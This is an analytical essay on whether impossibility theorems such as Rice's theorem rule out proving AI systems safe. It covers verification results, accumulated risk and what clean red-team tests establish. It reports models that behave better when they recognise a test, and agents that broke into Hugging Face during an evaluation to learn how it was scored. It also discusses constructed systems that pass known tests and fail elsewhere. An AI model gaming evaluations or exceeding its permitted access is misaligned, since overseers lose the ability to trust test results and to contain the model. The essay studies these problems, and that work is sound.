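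His reply works only if the configurations have no maximum size. If nobody can ever build a computer with more than, say, 10⁵⁰ bits of memory, the list of configurations is finite and the question is decidable again, however intractable. Trakhtenbrot's theorem also concerns a procedure for every possible statement, as claim A does. Particular statements about all finite sizes can still have short proofs. For example, computer scientists have proved, without checking each length separately, that standard sorting algorithms correctly order lists of every finite length.

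### Neural networks and the limits of testing

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, treats finite and unlimited systems separately. Agarwal, an independent researcher, posted it as a preprint and combines known results to show that no verifier can have all three of these properties:

- Soundness: it never certifies a misaligned system.
- Completeness: it never rejects an aligned one.
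- Tractability: its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the system.

The first theorem concerns computation. Rice's theorem makes alignment undecidable for Turing-complete architectures, which can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. Verification is NP-hard for feed-forward networks, which pass data through their layers once. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would give fast methods for thousands of other problems, in areas such as scheduling and circuit design, that have resisted decades of work. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it. Agarwal states that deployed language models are not strictly Turing-complete, because their text length and numerical precision have fixed limits, so only the NP-hardness result applies to them.

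The NP-hardness result is claim A with a time limit, and it concerns the worst case. A particular large network may still be quick to verify, and exact methods can still be used without a guarantee of speed. Großmann cites harder cases, including one type of transformer, the kind of network behind language models, for which verifying even simple properties can require an exponential amount of memory. He adds that such results do not make every restricted system or every alignment property hard to verify.

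Agarwal's second theorem applies to fast verifiers, which can examine only a limited number of inputs. An aligned system and a misaligned one may give identical answers to all of those inputs. A sound verifier then cannot certify either, so it rejects an aligned system. Agarwal's example is a system that takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. The system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 behave identically except on inputs between those values, so a tester who tries only other inputs cannot tell them apart.

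But a verifier who could read the code would look up θ and compare it with 0.05. Agarwal's definitions give the verifier the whole system, including its parameters, but in the proof it can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Even a tester without the code could distinguish the two systems by submitting 0.05 as an input. Agarwal obtains a general lower bound on errors by setting the boundary between aligned and misaligned systems after the tester has chosen its inputs. The theorem is a sound warning to a regulator who can only query a company's model, but it does not apply to verification in general.

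Agarwal also tested a small trained network with two inputs and 32 internal units, whose output was meant to stay at or above 0.5 throughout a square region. The verification method uses the network's weights to calculate guaranteed limits on its output. It certified boxes covering up to 49% of the region but was inconclusive for boxes covering 64% or more. For the whole region, it guaranteed only that the output stayed above about 0.0002. Agarwal treats this as a demonstration of the second theorem, but the method uses the weights and is not limited to testing inputs. The network was also only 95% accurate, so its output may actually fall below 0.5 somewhere in the region, in which case it was correct not to certify the whole region. An exact solver could probably have settled the question for such a small network.

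### Systems that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita's most original result, in a June 2026 preprint, concerns systems that modify themselves. He represents self-modification by a rule that turns each program into a successor, and asks whether a program and its successor are both safe or both unsafe. Under certain conditions, no algorithm can answer this for every program. The proof applies Rice's theorem a second time, because keeping the same safety status is itself a property that some programs have and others lack.

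The conditions are restrictive. One is that two programs that always give the same outputs must have successors whose outputs also match, however differently the two programs are written. A program that edits its own code might easily break this condition, since the edits may depend on how the code is written. Another is that a program with no output must count as unsafe, so the theorem as stated does not cover the property "never outputs something harmful". The theorem is easy to extend to this property, because the proof needs only one program whose status survives the change and one whose status does not.

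Gumbau Mezquita's corollary has a more serious problem. He says that even when people know the present version is safe, no algorithm can determine whether the next one will be. His own example contradicts this. He calls a program safe if it answers every input, and he chooses a rule whose successors answer no input other than 0. No successor is safe, so an algorithm that always predicts the loss of safety is always right.

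The corollary does hold for some other rules. Suppose a rule produces a successor that runs the old version on the input 0 and outputs something harmful if that run ends. Even if we know the old version is harmless, predicting the successor's behaviour would require solving the halting problem. So for some ways of changing programs, no single method can predict in every case whether a safe program's successor will also be safe, which is claim A for successors.

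Gumbau Mezquita reaches a stronger conclusion, that a system can have a lasting certificate of safety only once it has stopped changing what it computes. But a developer could let a system rewrite everything except a final filter of the kind Melo and colleagues describe. The system's behaviour could then keep changing while the same proof of safety covered every version. He accepts that restricting the permitted changes can take a system outside his theorem, though this somewhat limits its ability to improve itself. His definition of generality requires unlimited self-modification, so he would no longer count such a system as general, and the conflict between generality and certified safety comes largely from that definition.

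He also gives a formal version of Yampolskiy's endless series of controllers, in which any supervisor able to audit a general system must itself be general. This does not account for how much easier checking a proof can be than finding one. A short, fixed program can check a proof written by a far more capable system, as proof-checking software already does for mathematicians.

Another of his theorems concerns tests that examine a limited set of inputs at each stage. For any such test, he constructs an evolving system that behaves perfectly on those inputs and badly on all the others. The construction relies on knowing the test in advance, as Volkswagen did when it programmed diesel cars to reduce their emissions during laboratory tests. It proves that such a system exists but doesn't show how often training would produce one. Gumbau Mezquita accepts this limit, writing that whether a deployed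 system ever evolves in this way is "an empirical question about that system's specific behaviour". Results on monitoring have the same limit, including a proof cited by Großmann that no monitor can decide, for every action of a sufficiently expressive system, whether the action will cause harm.

### The claim that nobody can find a safe system

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025), a preprint, comes closest to claim D. Yao argues that training will almost never find a safe system and that nobody could recognise one if it did. Yao used language models to help develop the proofs, and a formal check of the main theorems in Lean, a proof-checking program, was still "in progress" at release.

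The first part of Yao's argument treats every possible neural network as a point in a space with one dimension for each parameter, since a network's behaviour depends on its parameters. Yao claims that the safe networks have measure zero in this space, meaning they take up no volume, as a line takes up no area on a floor. If that were true, random sampling would have no chance of finding a safe network. Yao then claims that the path a network follows during training will almost never meet the safe set either.

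Yao's proof that the set of safe networks has zero volume fails on its own assumptions. Yao gives each network a safety margin, counts a network as safe if its margin is at least ε, and states that the margin changes continuously with the parameters. If a network's margin is above ε, then by continuity every network with sufficiently similar parameters is also safe, so the safe set has positive volume. For example, suppose a system multiplies a number between 0 and 1 by a parameter w, and is unsafe if the result can exceed 1. Every positive w up to 1 is safe, and a system with w = 0.5 stays safe if w changes by 0.1.

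Even a correct proof would not have been enough for the claim about training, because a path can cross a set that has no volume, just as a person walking across a room can cross a line painted on the floor. Yao therefore needs the safe set to be even thinner, and assumes this as an axiom on the grounds that a system has to satisfy many safety constraints at once. But a constraint such as "keep the output below 1" usually removes part of the space and leaves a region with volume, as in the example with w.

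In Yao's own simulation, 0.372% of 50,000 randomly chosen simple policies had a hazard probability below the safety threshold of 1%. These 186 policies met Yao's standard before anyone had trained them to be safe, so the simulation does not suggest zero volume either. It shows that safe policies by this standard are rare but possible to find, although a hazard probability of nearly 1% would be intolerable in a superintelligence.

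The second part of the argument, about recognising a safe system, has a firmer basis. Yao turns any logical formula into a policy that is safe on exactly those inputs that make the formula true. The policy is perfectly safe only if the formula is true for every input. Checking this is coNP-complete, roughly as hard as the network verification problem that Agarwal discusses, and nobody knows a fast method that works for all formulas. Like Agarwal's first theorem, this result supports claim A for methods that must be fast in every case.

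Yao says that the difficulty remains when people will tolerate a few errors, but for a policy with m input bits, the proof covers only tolerances below one in 2ᵐ. Yao also says that a tolerance of one in a billion is well inside the hard region for any sufficiently complex system. Since 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion, the proof does not cover that tolerance for policies with 30 or more input bits. It does cover policies with 29 or fewer, but these have at most about 537 million possible inputs, few enough for an ordinary computer to try them all on a simple policy.

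Yao also offers an argument that doesn't depend on any of these theorems. Engineers use machine learning because they cannot write down all the rules for a task, yet they would need those rules to produce a complete set of examples of safe behaviour. Yao calls this a logical contradiction. But machine learning is useful because systems can often generalise from incomplete examples. If the argument worked, it would also show that no network could learn to recognise cats, since nobody can list all the rules for what a cat looks like. Mistakes about safety matter more than mistakes about cats, which is a good reason to worry about them, but this does not make safe learning contradictory. Elsewhere Yao writes that the results are "not a declaration of impossibility", which is hard to reconcile with the claim of a contradiction.

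### The theorems compared

| Theorem | Main assumptions | Claim it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Rice's theorem | Programs with no limit on memory; a non-trivial property of what they compute | A |
| Gödel's incompleteness theorems | A fixed, consistent set of axioms that includes arithmetic | B, for some programs and only relative to those axioms |
| Containment (Alfonseca and colleagues) | A machine that can simulate any program; a controller that must allow every harmless action | A, across inputs as well as programs |
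| Computational barrier (Agarwal) | Turing-complete architectures, or feed-forward networks if P ≠ NP | A; for feed-forward networks, only for fast procedures |
| Evidence barrier (Agarwal) | A verifier that sees only a limited number of outputs | A, for testing without access to the code |
| All finite configurations (Gumbau Mezquita) | No maximum size; a procedure that must handle every specification | A |
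| Self-modification (Gumbau Mezquita) | Successors that depend only on what the old program computes, and a rule that makes some safe programs unsafe | A, for whether a program's safety status survives a change |
| Verification of policies (Yao) | Policies that can represent any logical formula; error tolerances below one in 2ᵐ; P ≠ NP | A, for fast procedures |
| Scarcity of safe policies (Yao) | An extremely thin set of safe policies, which Yao assumes as an axiom | None; the proof of zero volume fails, and the claim about training, which would support D, rests on the axiom |

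## Whether the theorems apply to the systems people build

A company that wants to release an AI system needs to judge that system, not every possible program. Critics of the argument for halting therefore see no practical use for claim A, that no single procedure can classify every program correctly. They point to how engineers work and to two substantial programs that people have verified despite Rice's theorem. Their opponents reply that trained AI systems differ from those programs in ways that matter for safety.

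### Choosing which program to write

CSER, the Cambridge centre that replied to Alfonseca and colleagues in 2021, compares programming with mathematics. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Likewise, engineers routinely predict some of what a particular program will do. CSER adds that writing a program that is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. No engineer would accidentally write even the dispenser that runs the Fermat search, which nobody could have judged safe or unsafe before Wiles's proof.

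Alfonseca and colleagues assumed that a superintelligence could run any program as part of its own operation. CSER replies that designers could build a system that does not do this, and that an intelligent system would have little reason to, because the problems people want solved are not arbitrary. The first reply is more convincing, because a useful AI system might well have reason to run code from strangers, as web browsers do.

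In ordinary verification, undecidability mostly means more work for people. *User Experience with Language-Independent Formal Verification* (2019) explains that no prover (a program that helps to construct formal proofs) can work fully automatically on all programs, so users have to help. For some loops they must supply an invariant, a statement that stays true each time the loop repeats, and non-experts find these hard to write.

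Rice's theorem also applies to harmless everyday software. In their summary of Yampolskiy's paper on controllability, von Wendt and Ellen call safety "the most non-trivial property possible" and infer that nobody can automatically test AI systems for it. But non-triviality has no degrees. Adding two numbers correctly is also a non-trivial property, yet people build reliable calculators.

The essay *Taming the Fire of Intelligence*, which argues that safe general systems may be impossible, concedes the point about calculators but maintains that the burden of proof still falls on AI researchers. To guarantee safety, it argues, they would at least have to show that their system will not use arbitrary programs as it works. The seL4 kernel is a good test of this requirement because its job is to run other people's programs.

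### What people have verified

A kernel is the part of an operating system that has unrestricted access to the hardware and shares it among all other programs. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) report a proof about a kernel with 8,700 lines of C code. They wrote an abstract specification of what the kernel should do, then proved that every step the code can take matches a step the specification allows. They also proved that the kernel never crashes and that every request to it eventually finishes. They settled, for this one program, the kind of question that no algorithm can settle for all programs.

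Klein and colleagues' proof about the seL4 kernel holds for every possible user program, whether harmless, faulty or malicious. seL4 is therefore a counterexample to the requirement in *Taming the Fire of Intelligence*. But the guarantee covers only the kernel. A program with permission to send email can still send a fraudulent one, and running an AI system on seL4 would not make the system better aligned.

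The seL4 team spent 2.2 person-years designing and writing the kernel and about 20 on the proof, of which 9 went into tools and libraries and 11 into seL4 itself. They expected a similar proof for a new kernel to take 6 person-years. Most of the work went into more than 150 invariants, such as the fact that links between items in a list always point to the right neighbours. They also designed the kernel to be provable, for example by keeping interrupts mostly switched off while it runs. Students and other developers had found 16 defects in the C code by using it, and verification found another 144.

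The guarantee depends on assumptions. In 2009 the team assumed that the compiler, the hardware, 600 lines of assembly code and about 1,200 lines of start-up code were correct. For some types of processor, an automatic tool now checks the compiler's output, but seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* still lists the other three as assumptions. The proof that secrets do not leak does not cover timing channels, through which an attacker might infer a secret from how long an operation takes. The seL4 project has not proved every property for every type of processor. Klein and colleagues accept that their specification may not describe what users expect.

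CompCert is a compiler that translates C code into processor instructions. Its developers proved that whenever it compiles a program without reporting an error, the compiled program behaves in a way that the original allows. The theorem does not cover the compiled program's speed or memory use. According to CompCert's *Context and motivations*, about 10% of the compiler's algorithms remain unverified. The proof had taken 4 person-years when Leroy (2011) presented *Verifying a compiler*. The Hasp Project's *Formal Verification of Compilers* puts the total at 6 person-years by 2018 and names Airbus as a user.

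Researchers tested CompCert with a tool that generates random C programs and looks for compilers that translate them wrongly. The tool exposed more than 325 bugs in the compilers they tested. In about six years of processor time, it found no wrong translation by the version of CompCert under development in early 2011. According to a comment on Regehr's *Trust, But Verify*, the tool later found cases in which CompCert stopped with an internal error. The theorem permits such failures because it applies only when CompCert produces a translation.

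Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* describes validators, which check a translation after the compiler has made it. Whether a translation is faithful is undecidable in general, so a validator that never accepts a wrong translation must reject some correct ones. Engineers can tolerate this if it accepts the programs they need. Leroy notes that even a compiler that rejected every program would count as verified, though it would be useless.

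### Trusting people without proof

Nobody has verified a surgeon or a central bank either. CSER repeats Alfonseca and colleagues' observation that a person with paper, pencil and rubber could in principle carry out any computation. Yet people are largely predictable in principle, because they act for reasons. Hospitals check surgeons' qualifications, have a second person count the swabs and investigate deaths. Because of these checks, patients can reasonably trust a surgeon without a guarantee.

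Similar arrangements could justify trust in AI systems, but differences between AI and surgery weaken the comparison. Hospitals have long experience of how surgeons fail. Thousands of copies of an AI model can also share the same flaw, so unlike one surgeon's mistake, a failure can occur in many places at once. Independent checks also appear to be uncommon in alignment research. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The result is preliminary because the sample was small and only one person classified the papers.

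### Programs that come from training

Engineers wrote seL4's code line by line, but developers don't specify a large language model's behaviour that way. They choose the network's architecture, its training data and a measure of success. A training procedure then adjusts billions of numbers until the network scores well. The trained network has no specification for each part and no list of invariants.

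During the first stage of their proof, Klein and colleagues made roughly 500 changes to their two specifications. About half related to bugs, and the rest made the proof easier. Developers can retrain a network, but they have far less control over how its internal workings change.

Someone who trains a network and then tries to prove it safe is therefore closer to the universal checker's position. But training does not produce arbitrary programs, and there is no reason to expect it to create a network whose safety depends on an unsolved problem in number theory. The main obstacle is that the networks are enormous and nobody understands them well enough to write the proof. Rice's theorem does not explain this lack of understanding or show that it is permanent. CSER itself accepts that complex programs may still be unpredictable in practice and regards this as a serious source of risk.

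The summary by von Wendt and Ellen also includes the argument that a neural network is "not algorithmic" and that people therefore do not control it. This is mistaken, because a network running on a computer is an algorithm. If it were not, Rice's theorem would not apply to it.

### Systems that react to their testers

Tests are most informative when failures occur at random. If a program fails on one input in a thousand, 5,000 randomly chosen tests will expose the fault more than 99% of the time. But a system that can recognise a test might behave well in every test and still fail often in real use. Navaie argues that engineers in older safety-critical fields largely do not face this problem.

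Navaie also writes that "an apparent pass may itself be evidence of deceptive alignment", in which a system only appears to share its developers' aims. A pass is such evidence only if a deceptive system is more likely to pass than an honest one. If both are certain to pass, a pass does not change the probability of deception.

In 2025 and 2026, researchers measured evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use. Some showed models records of both and asked which were tests, while others looked for remarks about being tested in the models' written reasoning. Leading models could often recognise tests, and in some experiments models misbehaved less when they mentioned a test in their reasoning. Good behaviour in a recognisable test is therefore a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere. This does not establish that models intend to deceive, since they may have learned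 different habits for situations that look like tests.

OpenAI's agents reacted more directly to a test in July 2026, treating it as something to investigate and exploit. They broke into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation of their hacking abilities. METR, which investigated the incident, reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation was scored.

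The incident is evidence that a test can fail to contain the systems under test, and that agents may pursue a good score in ways their developers never intended. It is only weak evidence that AI systems hide dangerous behaviour from testers, because these agents misbehaved during the test itself.

### Changes after approval, and failures nobody can undo

If a system changes itself, its certificate may no longer apply. Gumbau Mezquita points out that if a new version starts work before its check is complete, the running system is uncertified. Making each new version wait for its check solves this but causes delay. He also considers re-testing to a statistical standard, such as 99.9% confidence, after every change, which he thinks comes closest to current industry practice. Such testing can miss failures outside the tested cases, and errors can also accumulate over many changes. If each certificate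 has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, the chance that a thousand in a row are all right is about 37%.

Engineers who change ordinary verified software also have to update its proof, but they can decide when to make the change. Most of today's language models keep the same parameters between releases, so they do not rewrite themselves in Gumbau Mezquita's sense. Agents built on them can still acquire new instructions, tools and stored notes that affect what they do. His point about uncertified versions applies in part to these agents, but much more strongly to future systems that redesign themselves.

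Failure may also have different consequences. A company can usually correct a software bug after somebody reports it, but nobody could correct an error that caused human extinction. Navaie argues that researchers cannot ethically test a system until it fails if the failure might be this severe. They need evidence that dangerous behaviour is absent, which is harder to obtain than evidence that a useful ability is present.

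Navaie compares this with commercial aviation, where designers aim to keep the probability of catastrophic failure below one in a billion per flight-hour. Navaie does not propose the same number for AI, because researchers lack the historical data and well-defined types of failure needed to calculate such a probability. The comparison supports demanding stronger evidence where the possible harm is greater and harder to reverse. This argument is about consequences, so someone who considers Rice's theorem irrelevant can still accept it.

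### How much the theorem adds

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 makes Rice's theorem largely unnecessary to the case for caution. If nobody had ever proved it, companies would still lack proofs that their models are safe, models would still recognise some tests, and OpenAI's agents would still have attacked Hugging Face. The theorem alone would give no more reason to stop AI than to stop writing compilers.

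Rice's theorem still has a modest use. When tests become less reliable, people will look for proofs instead, and a company might claim that its tool can certify any AI system as safe. The theorem gives customers and regulators a good reason to reject that claim if the tool is supposed to give a correct answer for every possible program. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) recommends asking computer science students which existing products make such promises.

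The same work goes too far in claiming that guarantees of aligned behaviour in AI systems "can never be total". A proof about one system can cover every case within its stated assumptions, as the proof for the seL4 microkernel does. No one yet knows whether anyone can produce a useful proof of this kind for an advanced AI system.

### Questions for a claimed application

Anyone who claims that the theorem prevents people from making a particular AI system safe should say whether that system is arbitrary or designed, whether it can modify itself, and whether it can react to its tester. The same questions apply to each part of the system, because engineers may be able to enforce a safety property without verifying all of it.

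*Intent-Driven Computing* (2026), a preprint about controlling AI agents, applies Rice's theorem to the property "This agent stays within its refund limit." It argues that the gap between what companies promise and what they can prove follows mathematically from how they currently control agents. The theorem rules out a check that correctly decides this property for every program. But a shop can still enforce the limit by sending every refund through a separate payment service that keeps a running total and refuses any payment that would push the total over the limit. The running total matters because, as the preprint notes, checks on individual actions can miss harmful combinations, such as many small refunds that together exceed the limit.

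Engineers can design the payment service to be simple, keep its code fixed and make it apply the same rule whether or not anyone is testing it. They can then verify it much as they would the hospital's tablet dispenser. The guarantee holds whatever the agent tries to do, as long as the agent cannot alter the service or reach the money by another route.

Guaranteeing that the agent never misleads a customer would be much harder. The payment service cannot enforce this, because the harm lies in what the agent tells people. The agent's behaviour comes from training, may change as it acquires new notes and tools, and may differ when it recognises a test. The shop would then have neither a proof nor fully reliable tests, which would be a good reason to limit what the agent may do. But the shop could not use Rice's theorem to estimate how often the agent misleads customers or how much harm it causes.

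## From "cannot be proved safe" to a probability of disaster

The shop in the refund example had no proof that its agent was honest, but it could not infer from this how often the agent lied. Step 3 of the argument for halting, that an advanced system without a guarantee carries a serious risk of catastrophe, likewise needs an estimate of how likely catastrophe is. Some advocates put it close to 100%. When the host of The Great Simplification asked Yampolskiy in September 2026 whether he had revised his 99% chance of extinction, he replied that the figure "just represents the impossibility of building a controlled superintelligence". He added that the nines do not correspond to any property of a model. His 99% therefore expresses how sure he is that control is impossible. He connected this to extinction by saying that it is then a question of time before the system does something to us.

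### No proof yet, no possible proof, and no safety

People often confuse three claims: that nobody has proved a system safe, that nobody ever could, and that the system is unsafe. Suppose a manufacturer had sold two tablet dispensers in 1960. One ran the Fermat search in the background and would release a ninth tablet if it found a counterexample. The other did the same for a conjecture by Leonhard Euler, which implies that no fifth power is the sum of four other fifth powers. Nobody in 1960 could prove either machine safe. Wiles showed decades later that the Fermat machine was safe, but the Euler machine was unsafe, because in 1966 two mathematicians used a computer to find that 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵.

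An inspector in 1960 could still have estimated the risk, perhaps from how often conjectures of this kind turn out to be false. She could not have estimated it from the missing proofs alone, or from a demonstration that no proof can exist, because Gödel's work shows that some programs are harmless even though this cannot be proved from their own axioms.

Rice's theorem is true whether every advanced AI system turns out to be harmless or the first one kills everybody, so it cannot be evidence for one outcome over the other. If capable people have tried hard to prove a system safe and failed, their failure can be weak evidence of danger, because an unsafe system has no valid safety proof. But nobody has come close to writing down what such a proof would have to show for a large language model, so the lack of one is little evidence of danger.

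Littlewood and Strigini (1993) similarly point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even if engineers knew a proof about a program was wrong, the program's true failure rate might be anything from very high to very low.

### How a constant risk adds up

A better argument for near-certainty is that even a small risk becomes large if people run it for long enough. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, from 2024, the host asked Yampolskiy for the chance that a superintelligence would destroy civilisation within a hundred years. Yampolskiy recast the question as whether people could create "the most complex software ever on the first try with zero bugs" and then keep it free of bugs for a century or more.

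Let p be the chance of a catastrophe in any one year, given that none has happened before. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through two is (1 − p)². So the chance of a catastrophe within T years is 1 − (1 − p)^T. With p at 1%, this is about 63% over a century and 99% over about 460 years. With a smaller p it rises more slowly, but it still approaches 100% as long as p never changes.

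In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli derive the same formula for a program that receives a sequence of inputs. Its main assumption, they say, is that the chance of failure per input stays constant. If that chance varies, they point out, an analyst has the harder task of estimating how it changes over time.

If the yearly risks p₁, p₂, …, p_T differ, the chance of a catastrophe within T years is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_T). This is never more than the sum of the risks, and is close to it when the risks are small. Suppose the risk starts at 1% and halves every year. The sum 1% + 0.5% + 0.25% + … never goes above 2%, so the chance of a catastrophe stays below 2% over any number of years.

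A falling yearly risk doesn't always keep the overall chance of catastrophe below 100%. If the risk is 1% in the first year, half of that in the second, a third in the third and so on, the sum of the yearly risks grows without limit and a catastrophe is certain eventually. But the sum grows so slowly that the chance of catastrophe reaches 50% only after about 10³⁰ years. As long as no single year has a 100% risk, the overall chance stays below 100% exactly when the yearly risks have a finite sum.

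| Yearly risk | Within 10 years | Within 100 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 9.6% | 63% | Certain |
| 1% divided by the number of the year | 2.9% | 5.1% | Certain, but extremely slowly |
| 1%, halving each year | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Equal chances of 0% every year and 2% every year | 9.1% | 43% | 50% |

The last row covers a case the simple formula leaves out, where p is unknown. The risk in the first year is again 1%, but the total can never pass 50%, because there is an even chance that the system is permanently harmless. Each year without a disaster is also evidence that the system is harmless. After a hundred such years, an observer who started with even odds should put the chance that the system is the dangerous kind at about 12%.

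In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) call the chance that a system has no faults its "probability of perfection". They argue that good engineering practice and proofs are evidence for this probability rather than for any particular failure rate above zero. The idea is useful here even though an AI system need only be free of catastrophic faults. Anyone who puts the chance of extinction at 99% must hold that there is at most a 1% chance that people build a lastingly harmless system.

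### Whether the risk falls fast enough

Yampolskiy thinks the risk will not fall, because future systems will keep learning and modifying themselves and malicious people will keep interfering with them. He accepts on the Lex Fridman Podcast that defenders can keep up for a while, but he expects the gap in intelligence to become too big eventually, since an attacker needs only one exploit. In effect, he is forecasting that p will rise. For the chance of catastrophe to reach 99% within a century, p would have to average about 4.5% a year.

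A bug also need not cause a catastrophe. Fridman objected that it is a big leap from a system doing something unintended to a system killing billions of people. Yampolskiy replied that today's failures do limited damage because today's systems have limited abilities, and that the damage will grow with the abilities. This is a good reason to expect the worst possible failure to become more severe, but a much weaker reason to expect the same of the usual failure. A fault in an airliner can kill everyone aboard, but most faults are only recorded in the maintenance log.

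Experience with ordinary software is only partly reassuring. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper includes data from tests of a command and control system whose engineers fixed faults as they found them. After 40 failures, the estimated average time to the next one was 289 units. After 130 failures, it was 1,054 units, so the failure rate fell by a factor of about 3.6 while the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up early, and engineers wait longer and longer for the rest. If this trend continued forever, the failure rate would keep falling, but the number of failures would grow without limit.

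Those engineers could learn from 130 failures because they survived all of them. AI developers can learn from minor failures and near misses, but not from extinction. Littlewood and Strigini also warn that an attempt to fix one fault may introduce another, and that there is no limit on how much worse this could make the program. Replacing an AI model with a more capable one is a far bigger change than fixing a fault and could raise the risk again.

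There are also reasons to expect the risk to fall over time. Developers may come to understand what happens inside their models, and trustworthy systems could help check new ones. The danger might even be concentrated in a short period that ends either in catastrophe or with lasting safeguards in place. Whether these influences outweigh those that raise the risk depends on engineering and politics. Rice's theorem cannot settle the question because it contains no quantity that changes from year to year.

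Hunt claims in Scientific American that a superintelligence would exploit any hole in its safeguards, however tiny. If so, better safeguards would shrink the holes, but p would stay near 100% until the last one closed. Yampolskiy offers some support for this view on The Great Simplification. He argues that researchers who isolate a dangerous system still have to look at its output, which the system could use to manipulate them or to find a flaw. He thinks isolation only gives them more time.

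Even if Hunt is right, the chance of disaster still depends on whether the system looks for a way out, and his claim does not help estimate that. He also assumes that there is always a hole to find, but no program, however clever, can crash the seL4 kernel if the assumptions behind its proof are true. Hunt's worry is strongest when applied to those assumptions and to the people around the machine.

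### What a clean test establishes

If nobody can prove a system safe, the obvious alternative is to test it. Suppose each of n independent trials has the same chance p of failure. The chance that all n go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. If they do all go well, the 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%, which is the solution to (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the answer is close to 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

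*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the rule to collections of harmful requests that researchers use to test AI models. If a model responds harmlessly to all 520 requests in one collection, the upper bound on its rate of harmful responses is 0.57%, or about one in 174. Passing every request in the largest collection the paper reviews, which has 2,100, lowers the bound to 0.14%. A model that gives a harmful response once in a thousand requests would have a 73% chance of responding harmlessly to all 313 requests in a smaller test. Reducing that chance to 5% would take almost 3,000 requests.

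A perfectly harmless model would get the same 0.57%, because that figure is an upper bound on the risk, not an estimate of it. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes statistical certificates for AI regulation, uses a more cautious formula called Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a bound of about 5.4% on the same 520 clean trials. The paper acknowledges that such caution could lead developers to abandon models that are safe enough, and that every certificate still carries a stated chance of being wrong.

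*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) considers the chance of meeting a kind of failure that no tester has seen before. With no data and no assumptions, any upper bound that a tester fixes in advance has to be 100%, because there could always be a great many rare failures still undiscovered. Reading that bound as a prediction that the system will fail would be a mistake, and near-certain forecasts of doom based on the lack of a proof rest on much the same mistake.

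When a failure would be a disaster, the rule of three requires impractically long tests. To support a claim of no more than one failure in 10⁹ hours, a tester needs about 3 × 10⁹ failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli consider a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. They calculate that a tester would wait on average over a million years for a single failure with one test unit, and 114 years with 10,000 units.

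Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result in 1993 by a different route. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for a period without failure should expect even odds that it will run for the same period again without failure. A tester who wants even odds of a million hours, but can test for only a thousand, must therefore more or less believe before testing that the program will last a million. They did not think aviation's target of one failure per 10⁹ hours was excessive, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

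AI developers have an advantage over aircraft makers because models are easy to copy. A million copies could complete 3 × 10⁹ hours of testing in about four months. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that faster computers had already made very long simulated tests feasible, and that the main doubt was then whether the simulator and the program that marks the results could be trusted.

Because copies cost little to make, total hours of use also add up quickly. At one failure per 10⁹ hours, a million copies running all year would produce about nine failures. By the rule of three, showing that the chance of any failure during a period of use is below 1% takes roughly 300 times as many hours of failure-free testing as there will be hours of use. That much testing is infeasible for a popular product, and it is no help if the failure would kill the testers.

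Multiplying small probabilities to get round this requires failures to be independent. Butler and Finelli consider three programs, written by separate teams, that vote on each answer. If each fails independently once in a million runs, two will fail together about three times in 10¹² runs. At one run a second, the chance of a system failure is then about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Without independence, it could be anything from zero to about 1% per hour. In an experiment with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs, John Knight and Nancy Leveson found far more simultaneous failures than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are difficult for everybody. Copies of an AI model that check each other have much more in common than those programs did.

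The trials must also be independent, and published results do not always include enough information to judge whether they are. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines zero or near-zero results reported by AI developers. One from OpenAI covers repeated attempts at a single task, while one from Anthropic counts tasks, with up to 30 attempts at each. The rule of three does not directly apply to these numbers. A "0%" reported without the underlying counts may also have been rounded down from a small nonzero rate.

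### When the system can recognise a test

All these calculations assume that the system fails as often in use as it does in tests. Littlewood and Strigini insist that testers of ordinary software choose inputs that are statistically representative of real use. Representative inputs may not be enough for some AI models, which can often tell a test from ordinary use.

Suppose a system recognises a share r of its tests and always behaves well in those, but fails at its normal rate p in the rest. Testers see a failure rate of (1 − r)p, so after n tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate in use is 3/(n(1 − r)) instead of 3/n. If the system recognises 99% of its tests, 2,100 clean results support a bound of 14% instead of 0.14%. If it recognises all of them, the tests give no bound, and more tests of the same kind don't help. Testers would also need to know r, which is hard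 to measure because the system behaves differently when it recognises a test.

Navaie argues that no finite set of tests could give comprehensive assurance about a general-purpose system, even one that cannot recognise tests, because its possible inputs and outputs are practically unlimited. He compares such testing with clinical trials, which cannot cover every kind of patient but still make claims about treatments more reliable.

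### Where a number could come from

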